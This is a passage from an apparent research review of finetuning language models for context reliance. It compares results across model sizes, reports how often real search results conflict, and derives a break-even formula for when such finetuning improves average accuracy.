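| Invented names | 45.9 → 58.7 | 42.9 → 61.7 | 52.0 → 59.2 | 48.8 → 61.8 |
| Python, one line | 52.4 → 51.8 | 40.2 → 57.3 | 52.4 → 51.8 | 43.3 → 57.3 |
| Python, several lines | 27.1 → 11.0 | 16.1 → 22.9 | 27.1 → 11.0 | 19.5 → 22.9 |
| Python, random span | 41.7 → 41.7 | 34.6 → 44.9 | 50.4 → 42.5 | 40.2 → 47.2 |
| Code blocks | 24.6 → 24.5 | 12.4 → 26.3 | 30.9 → 24.5 | 30.1 → 26.3 |
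| Code blocks, second set | 27.3 → 31.1 | 13.4 → 32.9 | 37.5 → 31.1 | 37.6 → 32.9 |

Both models improved on invented names, but on gaps of several lines the 3B model lost 16.1 points while the 7B model gained 6.8. Most training answers are one line long, and Erfanian and colleagues think the 3B model learned to keep every answer short, while the 7B model had enough capacity to learn the new task and still write longer completions. They recommend the method only for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

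The two models differ less on the trimmed scores. Many of the 7B model's original completions started well but ran on too long, so some of its gain came from learning to stop. Once trimming removes that advantage, the 7B model also loses on both sets of code blocks, by 3.8 and 4.7 points. The 3B model still loses more, at 6.4 points on each.

A model's score before finetuning may matter as much as its size. The 3B model started well ahead of the 7B model on gaps of several lines, and even after finetuning, the 7B model scored below the untuned 3B model. Another 7B model, StarCoder2, fell from 24.6% to 18.6% on this test after the same training. The test has only 118 examples. The 3B model's drop from 32 correct to 13 is too large to dismiss, but the first 7B model gained only eight examples.

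Code completion resembles answering from a document in that the output must be consistent with the surrounding text. But the study contains no conflicting inputs, because that text never contradicts what the model learned in training. Three of the benchmark's four error types mainly test recall of libraries, such as whether a function or package exists. Only the fourth, undefined variables, tests whether the model kept track of the code in its context. On that type, the 3B model improved by 9.2 points and the 7B model by 15.9. The study is therefore useful evidence about the losses from targeted finetuning on ordinary inputs, but weak evidence about context reliance.

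### Three separate questions about size

Asking whether the trade-off improves with model size could mean asking whether larger models resist their context more before finetuning, whether finetuning changes them less, or whether they lose less on clean inputs. The evidence suggests a different answer to each question.

Larger models often resist short false statements more than smaller ones do. *Memory vs. Context?* gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models more often gave the answer learned in training, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of such answers. This is partly because small models have learned fewer facts. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never named a book's author correctly without context, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they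 had no learned answer to override. The correlation was weaker, but still positive, for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which most of the models could name without context. Bi and colleagues also found larger models less faithful to their context.

The wording of the prompt can outweigh the effect of model size. Qwen3 32B gave the capital it had learned in training 2.1% of the time when the prompt contained a plain question, and 95.2% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is".

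Larger models can be better at resisting false statements but worse at ignoring irrelevant text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) used base models from two families to measure how much a word's appearance in the context raises the model's raw score for that word as the next one. In the Cerebras-GPT family, placing a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about the capital raised the false answer's score by an average of 9.69 in the 111-million-parameter model and 2.30 in the 13-billion one. Placing a random word such as "Calculator" before the same question raised that word's score by 0.82 in the smaller model and 1.97 in the larger one. An increase of 1.97 multiplies the word's odds by about seven relative to a word whose score doesn't change, but "Calculator" remains a very unlikely answer.

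Larger models have a less clear advantage when contexts are longer or more plausible. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' tests, eight misleading sentences lowered each untuned model's accuracy by 31% to 42% relative to its accuracy without context, with no steady trend from 0.6B to 14B. Jeripity Venkata found that the situation, such as whether the model had already committed to an answer, mattered more than the choice of model.

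Results disagree on whether finetuning changes larger models less. In CUB, the largest instruction-tuned model gained far less from finetuning on false one-sentence contexts than the smallest did. But Li and colleagues reported a very large effect on PaLM 540B, and Uzunoglu and colleagues found nearly the same effect on misleading contexts at every size. Among their tiny models, the larger ones depended more on examples.

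Even a consistent trend would be hard to interpret, because the same training recipe is not equally strong at every model size. Uzunoglu and colleagues used LoRA with rank 64 at every size. For a square weight matrix, the number of trained parameters is 12.5% of the matrix's own parameter count at a width of 1,024, as in the smallest Qwen3 model, but 2.5% at a width of 5,120, as in the 14B model. Raising the rank or the learning rate for the larger model might change its behavior as much as the smaller model's.

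The best-supported finding is that larger models lose less on clean inputs. CUB's instruction-tuned models lost less on clean Wikipedia passages as size increased, and the code study suggests the same. The contrast between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on irrelevant premises is weaker evidence for this pattern.

Uzunoglu and colleagues' off-topic training allows a cleaner comparison because it uses one model family and one recipe. From the smallest model to the largest, it changed accuracy with supporting context by −13.0, −5.4, −1.0, −1.5 and +0.9 points relative to the untuned models.

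The larger models still benefited from context after off-topic training, so better memory was not simply making up for a lost ability to read it. Supporting context raised the 14B model's accuracy over its no-context score by 21.9 points before finetuning and by 21.6 points after off-topic training. For the 0.6B model, this gain fell from 37.3 points to 19.1. A developer who finetunes a very small model on poorly retrieved documents could therefore lose about half of the accuracy gain from retrieval.

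## How often real inputs conflict, and when the trade pays

In most tests so far, researchers chose how many inputs would conflict. CUB, for example, uses equal numbers of clean, conflicting and irrelevant contexts on two of its three datasets. A deployed system gets whatever its searches return, and if conflicts are rare, a small loss on clean inputs can outweigh a large gain on conflicting ones.

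### How often search results disagree

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) counted conflicts in real search results. They searched Google for 1,510 factual questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, and kept the snippets from up to ten results for each. Annotators considered each snippet separately and recorded a conflict if the snippets gave different answers. For a question about when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out, the results pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

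About 25% of the questions in the QACC dataset had snippets with conflicting answers. The rate was almost 40% for questions beginning with "how" and about 20% for those beginning with "who". At least half the snippets supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicts.

These conflicts are between documents, not between a document and a model's memory, so training a model to follow its context doesn't teach it which date to give.

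The 25% figure is also rough. Only one annotator judged each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was 0.615, where 1 is perfect. Snippets can also make pages seem to disagree when they don't. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found snippets that gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota "first came", but the full articles were about different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.

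Cattan and colleagues had experts read longer extracts for 458 queries and label the kind of disagreement. They chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so their overall rate of 65% is a poor guide to ordinary searches. The mix of types is more informative. In 115 cases the sources gave different but compatible answers, in 115 they reported conflicting opinions or research, and in 62 some pages were out of date. Only five cases involved misinformation. Top search results are therefore much more likely to include an old page with last year's figure than a false claim such as that wood is magnetic.

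### Conflicts with memory, and newer counts

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, came closer to counting conflicts between documents and memory. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 questions from four datasets, each with ten passages from Google, and found such conflicts in 19.2% of the questions. The model's memory was right in 47.4% of the conflicts and the retrieved text in the other 52.6%, so the count seems to leave out disagreements where both were wrong.

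Because the split is nearly even, a model that always followed its documents would give the true answer in only slightly more of these conflicts than one that always ignored them.

More recent work has not replaced these figures. *ConflictScore* (2026) still cites Liu and colleagues' 25% as evidence that conflicts are common. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) give a newer count in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, but only for deliberately hard questions. In May 2026 they ran 100 such questions through an agent built on GPT-5.4, once with each of three commercial search services. At least one snippet contradicted the correct answer on 27% of the questions with Brave, 21% with Tavily and 28% with Firecrawl. With so few questions, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

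Missing evidence was a bigger problem for that agent than conflict. Depending on the service, it saw text supporting the correct answer on only 19 to 33 of the 100 questions, and it answered about a quarter of them correctly.

None of these counts comes from a deployed system. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around 491 real queries from production logs in fields such as law, medicine and energy, but they don't report how often conflicts or missing information occurred in those logs. They call both frequent in their introduction but later "sparse in natural logs", and they had to construct extra examples. A company that searches its own curated documents might well see fewer conflicts than someone searching the web, so 25% could be too high for many systems.

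### Prompting and finetuning on real search results

Liu and colleagues also used QACC to compare finetuning and prompting on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Microsoft. They wrote four versions of the task. The model had to either just answer from the snippets, take a majority vote if the snippets conflicted, find the "perturbed" snippets and ignore them, or explain its reasons before answering.

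For each version, the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, first with a prompt containing one worked example and then after LoRA finetuning on the 697 questions outside the test set. The training explanations were single sentences that the annotators wrote to justify their answers.

| Task version | Conflicting results | No conflict | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
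| Answer from the snippets | 42.5 → 44.4 | 52.0 → 51.3 | 49.6 → 49.6 |
| Take a majority vote | 44.9 → 44.4 | 55.1 → 55.9 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Find and ignore perturbed snippets | 44.0 → 38.2 | 54.8 → 49.0 | 52.0 → 46.3 |
| Explain, then answer | 43.5 → 47.3 | 55.8 → 57.3 | 52.6 → 54.7 |

Finetuning on explanations did best and improved results on both groups of questions. Majority-vote training added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gave the model no new information beyond the format. Most conflicts also have no majority, so a vote can't resolve them.

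Training the model to find perturbed snippets lowered scores by nearly six points in both groups. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch in the data. They had borrowed the method from work on artificially altered passages, but these snippets came from ordinary web pages that happened to disagree, so a model looking for signs of tampering would have little to find.

Much of the gain in exact matches from finetuning on explanations could come from phrasing. When answers were scored by how many words they shared with the reference, the overall score rose only from 66.8 to 67.2, and the score on conflicts stayed at 59.6.

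Prompting also improved results more than finetuning did. Asking for an explanation in the prompt raised exact matches by 3.1 points over the plain prompt, and finetuning then added 2.1. But the best wording varied by model. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 4.3 points on conflicts and 1.2 on the other questions when asked to explain, while GPT-4o mini did worse on conflicts with every added instruction.

All three models scored lower when the results conflicted, but this may be partly because questions that produce conflicting results are harder to begin with. The "no conflict" group isn't strictly a set of clean inputs, since ten snippets can agree with each other and still contradict what the model learned in training.

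### How real evidence differs from constructed evidence

Fact-checking is another source of real text. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, the dataset that CUB later used for its fact-checking test. It contains 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources, with up to five pieces of evidence for each. One piece was the fact-checkers' own summary. The others were passages that a ranking model picked as most relevant from pages found with Google and Bing. Two annotators judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was not enough to settle it.

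The result looks very different from CounterFact, where the evidence for a claim like "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC" may just repeat that sentence.

| | CounterFact | DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of evidence, in characters | 45 | 745 |
| Evidence that repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 4.6% |
| Evidence that contains a hedging word | 0.06% | 36.5% |
| Evidence insufficient to settle the claim | 0% | 50% |

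Conflicts with memory were also less common in DRUID, where Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict contradicted 58% of the supporting evidence, compared with 97% in CounterFact. Supporting evidence makes up only a sixth of DRUID, so these conflicts account for just under 10% of its claim-evidence pairs. Conflicts with refuting evidence would add to that share.

Documents conflicted on 451 of the 1,329 claims (34%), meaning that each of these claims had at least one supporting and one refuting piece of evidence. This share is higher than in QACC, as one would expect of claims that somebody thought worth checking.

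Hagström and colleagues measured how much models use evidence by how far it moved the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" in the right direction. They conclude that synthetic datasets inflate the results. Models responded much more strongly to supporting evidence in the synthetic sets than in DRUID, perhaps because constructed evidence is so direct. Language models also wrote the claims and some of the evidence in one synthetic set, ConflictQA, and models tend to favour such text. Refuting evidence in the synthetic sets also often pushed models away from the verdict it supported, which rarely happened with real evidence.

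But whether synthetic tests overstate context use on average depends on the prompt. The table gives average scores with a plain prompt and with a prompt tuned for each model. Higher scores mean more use of the evidence.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.05 |
| ConflictQA | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| DRUID | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.25 |

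With the plain prompt, both models used the synthetic evidence more than the real evidence from DRUID. With the tuned prompt, Llama used the real evidence more than either synthetic set. The researchers tuned the prompts on DRUID examples, which gives DRUID an advantage, but Llama's change is still strikingly large. Its tuned prompt included three worked examples and changed the question from whether the claim is true based on the evidence to whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Zhou and colleagues' Bob prompt changes the question in much the same way.

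### The break-even share

Suppose that finetuning gains *G* points on conflicting inputs and loses *L* points on clean ones, and that a share *p* of the inputs conflict. If the rest are clean, the average score changes by

$$\Delta = pG - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For the 32B instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model on NQ passages, Hagström and colleagues measured a gain of 5.0 points on conflicting inputs and a loss of 9.8 on clean ones in CUB. Finetuning therefore breaks even when 66% of inputs conflict (9.8 / 14.8). At QACC's conflict rate of 25%, it would lower this model's average score by 6.1 points. Even with both numbers at the favourable end of a rough 95% interval, the break-even share is about 45%, still above QACC's rate.

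The formula also shows whether any other result is a net gain. If a quarter of inputs conflict, a method has to gain three points on conflicting inputs for every point it loses on clean ones just to break even. At Wang and colleagues' conflict rate of 19.2%, it has to gain just over four, and at 10%, nine.

| Model and method | Test | Conflicting | Clean | Pays when conflicts exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
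| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, finetuned | NQ | +5.0 | −9.8 | 66% |
| Phi-3, finetuned to answer from snippets | QACC | +1.9 | −0.7 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, new prompt | NQ | +1.7 | −0.4 | 19% |
| Phi-3, finetuned to explain | QACC | +3.9 | +1.5 | 0% (always pays) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, finetuned | NQ | −12.3 | −16.6 | Never pays |

Both scores fall in the last row, so no mix of clean and conflicting inputs justifies the training. In the second row, the percentages imply that Phi-3 got four more of the 207 conflicting questions right and four fewer of the other 606, so its overall score didn't change. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, as could those from the new prompt in the third row.

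Whether finetuning helps overall can also depend on how answers are scored. When CUB finetuned the 32B instruction-tuned model and tested it on DRUID, the score for following the evidence fell by 1.5 points on clean inputs and 22.4 on conflicting ones, so by that measure finetuning hurts however often inputs conflict. But agreement with the fact-checkers' verdict on the same conflicting inputs rose from 41.8% to 61.8%. Weighed against the same 1.5-point loss on clean inputs, that gain makes finetuning better overall once more than 7% of inputs conflict. Some of the gain could again come from the model answering "False" more often.

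On ordinary questions, finetuning for context reliance looks worse when answers are scored by whether they are true. If the 5-point gain on NQ came entirely from the model switching from its memory to the document, then by Wang and colleagues' count, 52.6% of those switches would correct an error and 47.4% would create one. The gain would then raise accuracy by only about a quarter of a point, and the break-even share would rise from 66% to 97%. This assumes that the switches are a fair sample of real conflicts. It doesn't apply when someone asks what a contract provides, because they want the document's answer whether or not it is true.

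### What the formula leaves out

Many retrieved passages are neither clean nor conflicting. Wang and colleagues found that roughly 70% of passages from Google did not contain the answer, although with ten passages per question, one of the others often did. If irrelevant contexts make up a share *p*ᵢ of inputs and finetuning changes the score on them by *I* points, the condition becomes

$$p_c\,G - p_k\,L + p_i\,I > 0$$

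where *p*_c and *p*_k are the shares of conflicting and clean inputs. For the 32B model on NQ, *I* is −1.8, so irrelevant passages only add to the loss.

Irrelevant inputs could reverse this conclusion for the 7B instruction-tuned model. Finetuning raised its score on irrelevant passages by 17.1 points. With 60% irrelevant inputs, 30% clean and 10% conflicting, its average score would rise by about 4 points, even though it got worse on clean and conflicting inputs. But its accuracy on the irrelevant passages fell, so a developer who cares about correct answers should still not finetune it this way.

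Some errors also do more harm than others. If a hospital has just changed a recommended dose, a model that answers from memory could do more harm than one that gets a routine question wrong. Suppose an error on a conflicting input does *w* times as much harm as one on a clean input. The break-even share of conflicting inputs is then *L* / (*wG* + *L*). With 25% conflicts, finetuning the 32B model would be worthwhile only if *w* were above 5.9.

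Routing could avoid most of the loss by sending only suspected conflicts to the finetuned model and everything else to the original. Lee and colleagues' router can't do this because it checks only whether a passage is present. Suppose instead that a detector flags a share *h* of the conflicting inputs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones. If the flagged inputs are typical of their kind, routing pays when

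$$p\,h\,G > (1-p)\,f\,L$$

For the 32B model at 25% conflicts, the detector would have to be about six times as likely to flag a conflicting input as a clean one. That may be achievable, but current evidence isn't encouraging. When documents conflicted, the 13 models that Miao and colleagues tested pointed out the conflict in only 18.5% to 44.3% of cases. The researchers don't report how often the models flagged conflicts that weren't there. All 13 did better on cases where the prompt included rules for handling such problems, but those cases involved different questions from the ones without rules.

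To detect a conflict between the document and the model's memory, the system has to also ask the question without the document and compare the answers. This roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the extra call is short.

The most serious problem with combining the conflict rate *p* and the gain *G* is that they come from different kinds of conflict. QACC counts questions on which real web pages disagree with each other, while the CUB gain comes from single Wikipedia passages with one answer replaced. Finetuning that helps a model with a swapped date might not help it when pages refer to three different album releases. A developer could estimate both numbers from the same data by taking a few hundred logged queries, recording the model's answers with and without the retrieved text, and having someone check the cases where they differ. If the true rate is 25%, 400 queries would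 estimate *p* to within about four percentage points.
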